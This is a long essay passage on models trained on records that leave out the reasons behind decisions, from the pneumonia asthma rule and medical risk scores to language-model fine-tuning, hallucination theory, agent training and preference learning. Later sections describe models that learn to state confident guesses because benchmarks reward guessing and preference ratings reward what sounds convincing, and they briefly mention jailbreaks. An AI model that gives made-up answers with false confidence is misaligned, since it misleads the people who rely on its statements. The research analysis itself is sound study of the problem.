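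The rule was therefore true of the patients in the records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25 per cent would die at home. A model that predicts 5 per cent is right as long as doctors keep treating these patients as before. The prediction does harm only if someone uses it as a reason to send them home, because that decision depends on the 25 per cent risk of dying there. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that the same prediction would suit an insurance company, which only needs to know how many patients will die under the usual care.

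The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, and the researchers assumed that these had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to repair it, such as leaving asthmatics out of the training data, but they decided against using the networks on patients because nobody could see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The researchers went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, which gives each fact about the patient a weight and adds them up. The logistic regression model had also given asthma a weight that lowered the predicted risk, but a person could change that weight to zero or make it positive.

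The group had already tried to make its rules cautious. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, penalised labelling a patient who died as low-risk much more heavily than labelling a survivor as high-risk. With a penalty ratio of 30 to 1, the rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died. But this penalty doesn't protect against the asthma error, because it applies only to patients who died in hospital, and the asthmatics mostly survived there.

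### How good the evidence is

The asthma story has much better support than the story of the queen sacrifice. Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma among their inputs but print only two sample rules, neither involving it, so the asthma rule did not appear in print until about twenty years later. But Caruana had worked on the original project, and he and his colleagues found the pattern again when they trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients.

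The explanation is less certain than the pattern. The 2015 paper states it as a fact, but in Caruana's 2017 account the doctors on the project said that the rule was probably true and gave reasons that were also only probable. He adds a second reason, that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Sending asthmatics home would be very dangerous if they survived because of intensive care, but some of their lower risk would remain at home if they survived partly because they arrived at an earlier stage of the illness. Neither account includes a measurement of how much each reason contributed.

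### Reading and editing a model

The new model was a generalised additive model with some interactions between pairs of features. It calculates a patient's risk of death, $p$, as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $\beta_0$ is a baseline, each $x_j$ is one fact about the patient and each $f_j$ is a curve that the model learns from the data. The last sum covers only a few pairs, ten in this case. A doctor can look at every curve on a graph and see how much it adds to the risk or takes away.

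This didn't reduce accuracy. A common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The new model scored 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression.

Caruana and colleagues could repair the asthma error by deleting the model's asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Retraining the model without asthma would work less well, because related inputs, such as wheezing, could pick up part of the same pattern. Deleting the graph after training leaves the other graphs unchanged, but it makes asthmatics look like average patients, when the doctors thought their risk at home was higher than average. The doctors would have to estimate how much higher, because the records contain no asthmatics who stayed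 at home.

Making a model readable helps people find only the errors that look odd to them. Caruana and colleagues noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of dying from pneumonia, and suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The rule learner of the 1990s had found no rule about chest pain, so nobody had asked about it. Other errors could look reasonable. The model learned that cancer raises the risk, as any doctor would expect, but its graph can't show whether the increase would have been twice as large without good care.

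### A test order as a trace of suspicion

When a doctor orders a test because of an unwritten suspicion, the medical record still includes the order, which reflects some of the doctor's judgement whatever the result.

*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms in hospital data, describes how hospitals routinely take blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the medical team's rounds three or four hours later. If staff take blood at another time, it is often because a patient has worrying symptoms. The time of day at which someone orders a test therefore predicts death, in some cases better than the result does, as a 2018 study by Agniel, Kohane and Weber found.

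The amount of testing carries similar information. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics, using anaesthetists' ratings of their general health. Patients rated class 4, who have a severe, life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore select unusually sick ones.

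Researchers can mistake such patterns for biology. In one case the review describes, they thought that blood sugar in critically ill patients rose and fell with the body's daily clock. Later work showed that at least part of the rhythm appeared because staff tested sicker patients more often.

The pneumonia model seems to have picked up a trace of doctors' judgement. It predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded value for urea nitrogen, a blood test of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. But Cooper and colleagues explain that the database stored both missing and normal values as zero, so some of the lower risk may come from patients who had the test and got normal results.

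A test order, like the brake light on the dashboard, is a sign of a decision that someone has already made. Test orders make predictions more accurate as long as doctors order tests because they suspect a problem. If a hospital begins to test every patient every four hours, the timing of a test no longer reflects anyone's concern, and a model that relied on it will become less accurate. If doctors instead wait for the model to flag patients, they will order fewer of the tests it relied on to do so. A doctor who ordered a test at three in the morning also learns little from a program that rates the patient as high-risk because of that order.

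### Outcomes that exist only for some people

Cooper and colleagues had no records of patients treated at home. They therefore had to assume, as they openly stated, that someone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named the general problem "selective labels". The outcome a program needs to learn from is known only for people who received a particular decision. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases him.

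Selective labels could even produce the asthma pattern without any difference in treatment. Suppose that 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma and 1,000 don't, and that asthma makes no difference to survival. In each group, half the cases are mild, with a 2 per cent risk of death, and half are severe, with a 20 per cent risk. Doctors admit every severe case and, to be safe, every mild case with asthma, but only 100 of the 500 mild cases without it.

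| Group | Admitted to hospital | Deaths in hospital | Death rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |
| Without asthma | 600 | 102 | 17% |

Asthma appears to protect patients because most people with mild pneumonia and no asthma never reached the database. Adjusting for the 46 facts in each record would correct for some of this, since they include many signs of severity, but not for anything that influenced a doctor's decision and was never recorded. This explanation doesn't appear in any of the accounts of the pneumonia project. If it is right, the asthma rule is false even as a description of all pneumonia patients who received the care of the time.

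Researchers often build models on selected patients in this way. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who had received the treatment, yet 11 said their main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

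### Comparing lenient and strict judges

One way to deal with selective labels is to use differences between decision-makers. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied the problem in bail decisions, where some judges release many more defendants than others.

In an invented example, a court randomly assigns 1,000 cases to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 fail to return for trial. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 fail to return. A program ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and marks the 200 riskiest for detention. This leaves 700, the same number as the strict judge released, and the court knows whether each of them returned. If 70 of them failed to return, the program would have had 35 fewer failures than the strict judge while detaining the same number of people.

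The comparison is fair only if the two judges see the same mix of cases, which is why random assignment matters. It also doesn't cover the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge detained. He may have noticed something about them in court that isn't in the records. The result therefore applies to a program that works on cases he has already screened, and a program that decided alone might do worse. The comparison also counts only failures to return, so a strict judge who was also trying to prevent violence might have had good reasons for his choices.

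In medicine, the equivalent of the lenient judge is a doctor who sends many patients home. If an emergency department's rota assigns patients to doctors roughly at random, researchers could compare a program with the more cautious doctors. But they couldn't test a program that sends home more patients than the least cautious doctor does. This limit could have mattered a good deal to the pneumonia project, which hoped to increase home treatment.

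### Risk scores that doctors use now

QRISK3 estimates a person's risk of heart disease or stroke over ten years, and doctors in the United Kingdom use it to decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. Ideally, they would know the person's risk without statins. But van Geloven and colleagues explain that the developers ignored that some people in the data started taking statins during those ten years. The score therefore gives the risk "under current care", which includes the effect of any treatment that similar people later received. A person may get a low score because similar people usually went on to take statins, and that person's risk without statins might not be low.

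Adding treatment as an input to the model doesn't solve this. PREDICT, a similar model from New Zealand, was trained on data from more than 400,000 people and includes an input for whether the patient takes medication for high blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, it gives a five-year risk of 15 per cent. If a doctor changes only the medication input to "no", the predicted risk falls to 11 per cent, even though stopping her tablets wouldn't make her safer. People who take them have usually had high blood pressure already, and the model has no input for an earlier diagnosis.

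Such a misreading nearly changed policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the records of 17 million British adults, smokers appeared less likely to die of the disease once a model took into account other facts about them, including lung disease, which smoking can cause. The researchers warned against reading this as cause and effect. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers at first read it that way, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

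These cases show what doctors and officials can get wrong about a number, but they don't measure harm to patients. For QRISK3, the size of the error would depend on how many people in the data started statins and how well the drugs worked for them.

### Harm that improves the score

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model's predictions can look better than before even when the model is doing harm. A hospital might therefore miss the harm if it expects a harmful model's predictions to start failing.

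In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most. The numbers below are invented.

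| | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when only slow-growing tumours do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours | 600 | 600 |
| 1,000 patients with fast-growing tumours | 400 | 200 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 200 more deaths within six months, yet the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. It had predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, and they do even worse without treatment.

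Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC cannot fall in this way if a treatment helps every kind of patient and the hospital gives it only to those with a good predicted outcome. The proof assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody. Switching to this policy does harm if the hospital had treated everyone and good if it had treated nobody, but the AUC rises in both cases.

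The reverse can happen when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks in 10 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another group of the same size, and a drug then halves the rate in the second group. The drug prevents 150 heart attacks for every 1,000 high-risk patients, but the model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56, so a hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it.

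Monitoring could probably have caught the asthma error. If hospitals had sent asthmatics home and many had died, the model's low estimates of their risk would have looked wrong, as long as somebody recorded deaths at home.

A second kind of check, calibration, compares predicted rates with actual ones. The radiotherapy model predicted that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but after the change only 20 per cent did, so this check would have revealed a problem. Researchers report calibration much less often than measures like the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues noted in a 2023 preprint that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI also concentrates on predictive performance.

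The same work concludes that a model is useless for decisions if it stays well calibrated after a hospital starts using it. A model can stay calibrated only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference to the outcome. The mathematics is right, but such a model can still be useful. The pneumonia project aimed to identify patients who would survive just as well at home. If it had found them, its predictions would have stayed accurate, and the patients would have avoided an unnecessary hospital stay.

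### Trials, stated treatments and written reasons

The most direct way to find out how patients would do at home is to choose at random who goes home. Cooper and colleagues ruled this out as unethical because it would have sent home some severely ill patients who needed a hospital. They suggested giving the prediction model to a randomly chosen group of doctors, then comparing outcomes for all their patients with outcomes for all the other doctors' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also recommend this kind of trial, with randomly chosen care-givers. It tests whether patients do better when their doctors have the model.

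Such trials have to be large, because deaths among low-risk patients are rare. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 1 to 1.5 per cent at the usual level of significance, a trial would need about 7,700 low-risk patients in each group. In practice it would need more, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. The result would apply only to the model as those doctors used it. Comparing death rates before and after a hospital adopts the model is cheaper, but other things may have changed at the same time.

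A second remedy is to predict the outcome for a given treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues want models that estimate a patient's risk with and without the treatment, so that doctor and patient can compare the two. Researchers can sometimes estimate both risks from existing records, if the records include the confounders and enough patients who received each option. Records in which every asthmatic went to hospital would include no asthmatics who received the other option.

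Cooper and colleagues planned to use a database that covered patients treated at home as well as in hospital, and to predict outcomes separately for each setting. Separate predictions alone would have repeated the problem with PREDICT, because doctors send home the patients who look well. Treatment at home would then seem safer than treatment in hospital, even for people who needed to be admitted.

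Doctors could also write down why they chose a treatment. A note that a patient went to intensive care because of asthma would have let the researchers check their explanation of the rule, and a note about how ill a patient looked would let them adjust for it. Writing these notes would take busy doctors time on every case, and it can't be done for old records. Michie and Hayes-Michie's argument about expert skill also applies to experienced doctors, who may not be able to say what worried them about a patient and may instead give a reason that sounds respectable.

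## Text and computer records that leave out the reasoning

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, in which people often give their reasons, but the text still leaves out much of what produced it. Doctors seldom write down why they chose a treatment. An obituary gives a date of birth without the writer's source, and a textbook gives the finished proof without the failed attempts.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or part of a word across a huge collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns the same way from a much smaller set of questions and instructions, each paired with a good response from a person or another model. Both stages are behavioural cloning, with the next word or part of a word as the action. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses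 and a person or a program scores them.

### Copying a writer who knew more

Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) describes what happens when the person who wrote the text knew more than the model does. Let $h$ be what the writer knew and $x$ what he wrote. An imitator that can't see $h$ but otherwise predicts perfectly produces $x$ with probability

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

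This gives the same results as guessing $h$ and then writing like someone who had observed it. Suppose a model has to continue "She was born on" for a person whose birthday wasn't in its training data. People who write those words have nearly always looked up the date, so they go on to state it. The model spreads its probability over 365 dates, picks one and writes it just as firmly, and is wrong 364 times out of 365. It still imitates well, because nobody without the date could predict the writer's next words any better. It also won't stop to check the date, because the writer didn't need to, just as the learner at the two doors never listened. If the model then treats the date it made up as evidence, this is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

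Gao points out that developers get no warning when this happens. They can try to give the model everything the writer knew, but if they forget something, the model fills the gap with a guess that looks like any other statement. He adds that the problem can occur even when no information is missing. A model that copies how often people use a calculator will use it too rarely if it is worse at mental arithmetic than they are, and too often if it is better.

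### Teaching a model to answer anyway

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to fine-tuning in a public lecture in April 2023, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, he thinks of a pre-trained model as containing a graph of facts, and of fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads answers from the graph. If the graph contains the fact that Star Wars is science fiction, training the model to give that answer teaches it to report what it has stored. But suppose the training data also includes a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the film isn't in the graph. Training on the correct answer, "Solo", then teaches the model to produce a name when it has none stored.

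In the same month, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg spelled out the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). He limits it to questions that a model must answer from what it has already learned, which excludes tasks like summarising a given text or writing a story. When a training example contains an answer the model hasn't already learned, the model can memorise that one answer, which does little harm or good, or it can generalise and learn to make things up. The people who write the examples can't avoid such questions, because they don't know which answers the model has already learned.

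Goldberg concludes that training a model to answer truthfully requires reinforcement learning. A model that guesses will usually be wrong and score badly, so in the long run it should learn to rely on its internal knowledge or to abstain. He suggests a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. But a model that never outputs "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so he would first train it on some supervised examples of that answer.

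His argument also applies to developers who train a small model on ChatGPT's answers. The small model stores different facts from ChatGPT, so it learns to make up some answers and may learn to withhold others that it could have given correctly.

Goldberg says that this argument, unlike others for reinforcement learning, provably holds. I don't think it does, because whether a model memorises or generalises is an empirical question. Readers of his post raised two related objections. One was that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so the model may add the new fact to its graph. The other was that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, found that models hallucinated (produced plausible but false statements) less after supervised fine-tuning than after pre-training alone or after further reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement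 learning was small and held only for the largest model.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture on Google's PaLM 2-S. They first measured which short factual questions, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is, the model could already answer. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, as happened for about 36 per cent of the questions.

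They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets drawn from different classes. The table shows the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly when training stopped at its best point (after 5 to 10 passes through the examples) and after 50 passes. The last two columns cover only facts for which the original model's most probable answer was always correct. No test question was in the training set.

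| Original model's record on the training facts | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Most probable answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

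After 50 passes through facts that were new to it, the model got nearly half of the well-known facts wrong. Accuracy fell late in training because the model learned new facts much more slowly than known ones. In mixed sets, removing the new facts made almost no difference if training stopped early. Training on new facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that weren't in the training set, though by less. The model trained on facts it could already answer perfectly wasn't the best either, because it did worse on less certain facts.

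In another test, half of the training examples were unknown facts, and Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the ordinary version answered every question and got 43.0 per cent right. The relabelled version answered 58.7 per cent of the questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Relabelling therefore reduced correct answers from 43 to 36 per cent of all questions, and wrong answers from 57 to 22 per cent.

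These results fit Schulman's prediction, but instead of learning to make things up, the model may have lost old facts as it stored new ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on other models and tried to distinguish between the two explanations. On a small Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93 per cent, then fell to 78 as the model learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent.

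Kaplan and colleagues then trained the model on invented facts, some about places with city-like names, such as Bergadena, and others about places with random codes, such as Loc_fcfb42. The city-like names made the model forget real facts, and it forgot more as it learned more names. The codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. If the model were acquiring a general habit of answering regardless of what it knew, both kinds should have caused similar forgetting. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

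That is good evidence about forgetting but weaker evidence against a habit of guessing, because a random code looks so unlike an ordinary name that a model could learn to guess only when it sees such a code. The study also counts only questions that the model used to answer correctly, whereas Schulman's argument is mostly about questions that the model could never answer.

For facts that a model never had, the more relevant result comes from Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. When a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, its answer tends to resemble the responses that accompanied unfamiliar examples in its training. If those responses were confident, it tends to answer confidently, and if they were "I don't know", it tends to say that. So both explanations may well be right. Interference may damage facts that the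 model already had, while imitation may determine how it answers questions about facts that it never had.

The two explanations suggest different fixes. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model briefly on known facts, keep a frozen copy, and then penalise the model for moving away from the copy's predictions while it learns new facts. This reduced forgetting of old facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The method helps the model retain old facts but doesn't teach it when to abstain.

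Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, change the demonstrations to fit what the learner knows. They took 3,468 responses written by volunteers and had a model split each one into separate claims. That model also wrote five questions for each claim that required knowledge, and the model to be fine-tuned answered each question twice. If the answers didn't support the claim often enough, or contradicted it too often, the claim was removed. About 79 per cent of the claims survived. Some responses had so little left that they could be rewritten as refusals.

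The fine-tuned model then wrote biographies of 500 people. The unsupported claims below follow from the percentages that Becker and colleagues report.

| Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Rewritten to fit the model's knowledge | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Training on the rewritten data cut the model's unsupported claims by more than three quarters, but it also cut the supported ones by half. Becker and colleagues describe the model as responding more cautiously, not as writing more factually while covering the same amount. On a second set of subjects, which the model knew better, unsupported claims fell by about half and supported ones by about a quarter. They report the same effect when training sets differ only in their share of known claims, which strengthens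 the case that the mismatch between the data and the model's knowledge causes false statements.

Simply training the model on its own responses produced a supported share of 34.0 per cent, slightly lower than with the original responses, presumably because the model's false claims became training data.

### Why accurate text still produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, place the origin of false statements earlier, in pre-training, and show that they arise even if every document is true. The proof compares writing with a simpler task. Take a collection that is half valid statements and half random errors, and sort it by whether the model gives each statement more than a certain small probability. If the model can't sort well, it must also make errors when it writes:

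$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is its error rate in sorting. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and wrong responses available, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For a birthday absent from the training data, the model can sort no better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is ½. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If $\delta$ is zero, the model must be wrong at least $1 - 2/364$ of the time, or 99.5 per cent. This is close to the error rate of an imitator that picks a date at random, which is 364 in 365.

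The last term, $\delta$, connects this to imitation. It is large if the responses to which the model gives high probability make up a much larger or smaller share of its output than of real text, and ordinary pre-training pushes it towards zero. A model could avoid nearly all errors by saying "I don't know" far more often than people do, but it would then imitate its training text badly. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is therefore inevitable only for models that fit the text well. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, wouldn't hallucinate.

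"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a way to estimate the error rate for arbitrary facts like birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong. The number of facts that occur only once indicates how many others the data missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

This account overlaps with Schulman's, because in both the model copies people who stated facts that the model can't recover. But Kalai and colleagues' theory also covers errors that don't involve missing facts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one.

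The theory also depends on the definition of hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it's true. The 2025 bound applies under either definition because it assumes that all the training text is true.

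To explain why later training hasn't removed the problem, Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer simply right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess can only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to score

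$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

Under this rule, the ranking of Gekhman and colleagues' two models depends on the penalty for a mistake. With no penalty, the model that always answers scores 43 points per hundred questions, and the model trained to say "I don't know" scores 36. With $t$ at 0.5, a mistake loses a full point, and the scores become −14 and +14 respectively. The second model moves ahead once the penalty exceeds about a fifth of a point.

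Kalai and colleagues' argument about testing is a deduction supported by a survey of benchmarks. It shows what developers would be rewarded for if they pursued high scores, but not how many false answers that pursuit has caused.

### Writing in the missing thoughts

Limiting a model to what it knows makes it more cautious, but doesn't teach it how the writer got from one step to the next. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan and colleagues (2025) try to reconstruct that reasoning by treating a text as the visible result of hidden thoughts. They give a language model a passage split into two parts, and the model inserts between them the thoughts that could have led the writer from the first to the second. They instruct it to supply the background knowledge the writer takes for granted and the reasoning behind each claim, with step-by-step derivations.

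The model then trains on the text and the thoughts together. It learns to infer thoughts from a finished text ($q(Z \mid X)$) and to produce both thoughts and text ($p(Z, X)$). Ruan and colleagues hypothesize that a model will learn more from the same amount of text if the thoughts are included. They also hypothesize that training on thoughts makes the model better at inferring them, so that it can improve its own training data.

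Suppose a text says that a hall with 17 rows of 24 seats holds 408 people. A model given only this sentence has to predict 408 in a single step. If the inserted thought gives the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, each step is easy to predict, and the method works for other halls. The inserted steps are valid even if the writer used a calculator or copied the number from a brochure.

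Inserted thoughts can supply reasoning that the model could have done from what it sees, but not facts that only the writer had, such as the birthday in an obituary. The model that writes the thoughts can see the whole obituary, so it might insert "the parish register gives 14 May". A model trained on many such passages will learn to write that kind of thought before it states a date. For someone it knows nothing about, it will then invent a register entry as well as a birthday. In Gao's terms, it writes down its guess about $h$ before acting on it, which makes the false statement look better supported.

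Records of people using computers leave out even more. A typical recording is a series of screenshots, each followed by a click or some typing. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) adds written reasoning to such recordings so that an agent (a program that carries out tasks by taking actions) can learn why a step follows from what is on the screen, as well as where the person clicked.

An explanation that someone adds afterwards may not give the person's real reason. Suppose an office worker saves a spreadsheet under a new name because one client wants a separate file every month, but the added explanation is that she did it to protect the original from mistakes. An agent that learns the added reason will do just as well on most spreadsheets, but it will make a new copy of another client's file where she would have saved over the old version. If agents trained with explanations complete more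 tasks than agents trained on the same clicks without them, the explanations are useful but not necessarily true, because a false reason that leads to the same actions on the test tasks would work as well.

The real reason matters most when the agent has to act for a particular person or in a situation unlike the recorded ones. When two reasons would have led to the same clicks, the recordings can't be used to tell which one the worker had, and a model that writes explanations will tend to give the more common one. Asking the worker at the time would often reveal the real reason.

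### Trying actions that the expert did not take

An agent can also find out what is wrong with the alternatives by trying them. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), a language-model agent starts from expert demonstrations, but also tries its own actions and records what happens next. It learns from the resulting screen, message or error, without needing a reward or score.

The agent learns from these records in two ways. In implicit world modelling, it learns to predict the state that an action leads to. In self-reflection, it learns from written explanations of why the expert's action was better than the agent's alternatives, given the results of each. These explanations are better supported than those a model writes from the demonstration alone, because they refer to results that occurred.

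*Agent Learning via Early Experience* reports that both methods beat plain imitation in every environment and at every model size tested, with the same number of training steps. In tasks that used software tools, agents misused the tools less often and called them in a better order. Self-reflection often helped more when the agent's errors were logical. Performance also improved in the environments with the most complex actions and observations, which the paper describes as among the hardest cases.

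The approach covers some of the situations missing from expert records, much as the random moves in Giraffe's training positions do. An expert who never enters a date in the wrong format leaves no record of the error message, but an agent that tries it sees the message. However, the agent can't always tell from the result of an action whether it was a good idea. It will see the same confirmation whether the email it sends is rude or polite. It also needs somewhere safe to experiment, because it can't always take back an email it has sent.

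### Preferences with unrecorded reasons

When no measurable result separates good responses from bad ones, developers often ask people, called annotators, to compare two responses, and then train a reward model on their choices. The model can learn to reward features that merely accompany what people prefer, as the robots' reward models did. Learning from the annotators' choices is also harder if they judge by different standards and nobody records which standard each one used.

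Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that annotators used to make their judgements but that is missing from the reward model's input. Preference learning assumes there is no hidden context. If there is, a single score for each response has to average over it.

Suppose annotators compare three answers to a question about a sprained ankle. Answer A gives brief instructions, B gives instructions with sources, and C gives only sources. Sixty per cent of the annotators imagine someone in a hurry and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 per cent imagine someone who wants to check the facts and rank them B, C, A. If they compare each pair equally often, A beats both B and C in 60 per cent of comparisons, and B always beats C.

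The usual reward model, which gives each answer one score, fits these comparisons best when it puts B first. It predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do. Without C, the same annotators would have put A first. The model gives B a high score because B did well against C, a poor answer. B is also a reasonable compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second, but that isn't the reason for its high score. A record of whether the person asking was in a hurry would allow a different answer for each group.

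More comparisons from the same mixture of annotators won't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range is a sign of hidden context, and developers can then avoid responses that score very badly under some standard.

Suppose half of the annotators judge how helpful a response is and the other half judge how harmful it is. Detailed instructions for stealing a car might get 10 from the first group and 0 from the second, while a refusal might get 4 from both. The instructions have the higher average, 5 to 4, but a developer who compares the lowest scores will pick the refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues connect hidden context with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give responses its developers tried to prevent. If the annotators merely disagree about taste, however, choosing by the lowest score favours bland responses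 that nobody minds.

### Outcomes that a program can check

A developer can train a model without demonstrations or preferences if a program can check the results. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* includes reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks in a sample outline of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and preference tuning. The model tries to solve a mathematics problem with a known answer or write software that passes automatic tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Nobody has to record how an expert would have reasoned, because the model can find its own working method, as chess programs did through self-play.

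For such tasks, this removes the dependence on recorded reasoning, but not all dependence on human records. People still have to write the problems and tests, and training can only strengthen attempts that the model sometimes makes, which at first come from what it learned by imitation. In June 2026, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still described imitation learning as the dominant paradigm for understanding how language models train. The paper studies on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own text and learns from a teacher's feedback on it. This is close to DAgger, but a stronger model usually takes the expert's place. In work on computer use, *CUA-Master* (2026) cites both research that trains agents on human demonstrations and research that trains them by reinforcement learning as they act.

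Rewarding a model for outcomes that can be checked doesn't necessarily teach it to admit what it doesn't know. SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, accepts a change to a program if it passes the tests and gives no credit for admitting failure. A model trained on such rewards has the same incentive to guess as one that developers select by benchmark scores. For reinforcement learning to work as Goldberg hoped, a wrong answer has to score lower than no answer. The effect of learning from human preferences is also less clear than he expected. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced hallucinations, but *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still describes its effect as debated.

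Long answers are harder to check than short ones. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that long answers are seldom completely wrong and more often mix true and false statements, or contain one mistake in a hundred lines of code. A ranking of two answers shows which one a person preferred, but not how much more accurate it was, and the person may lack the information to verify either. According to Schulman, training on such rankings rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right".

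Goldberg suggested having a program compare the model's answer with a human one and reward the model when the two agree in meaning. The model can then use its own words, but the human answer leaves out the writer's reasons, just as a demonstration would. Some requests, such as whether to take a job or how to tell a friend bad news, have no reference answer that everyone would accept. The person who asked may find out years later how the decision turned out, but not how the alternative would have gone.
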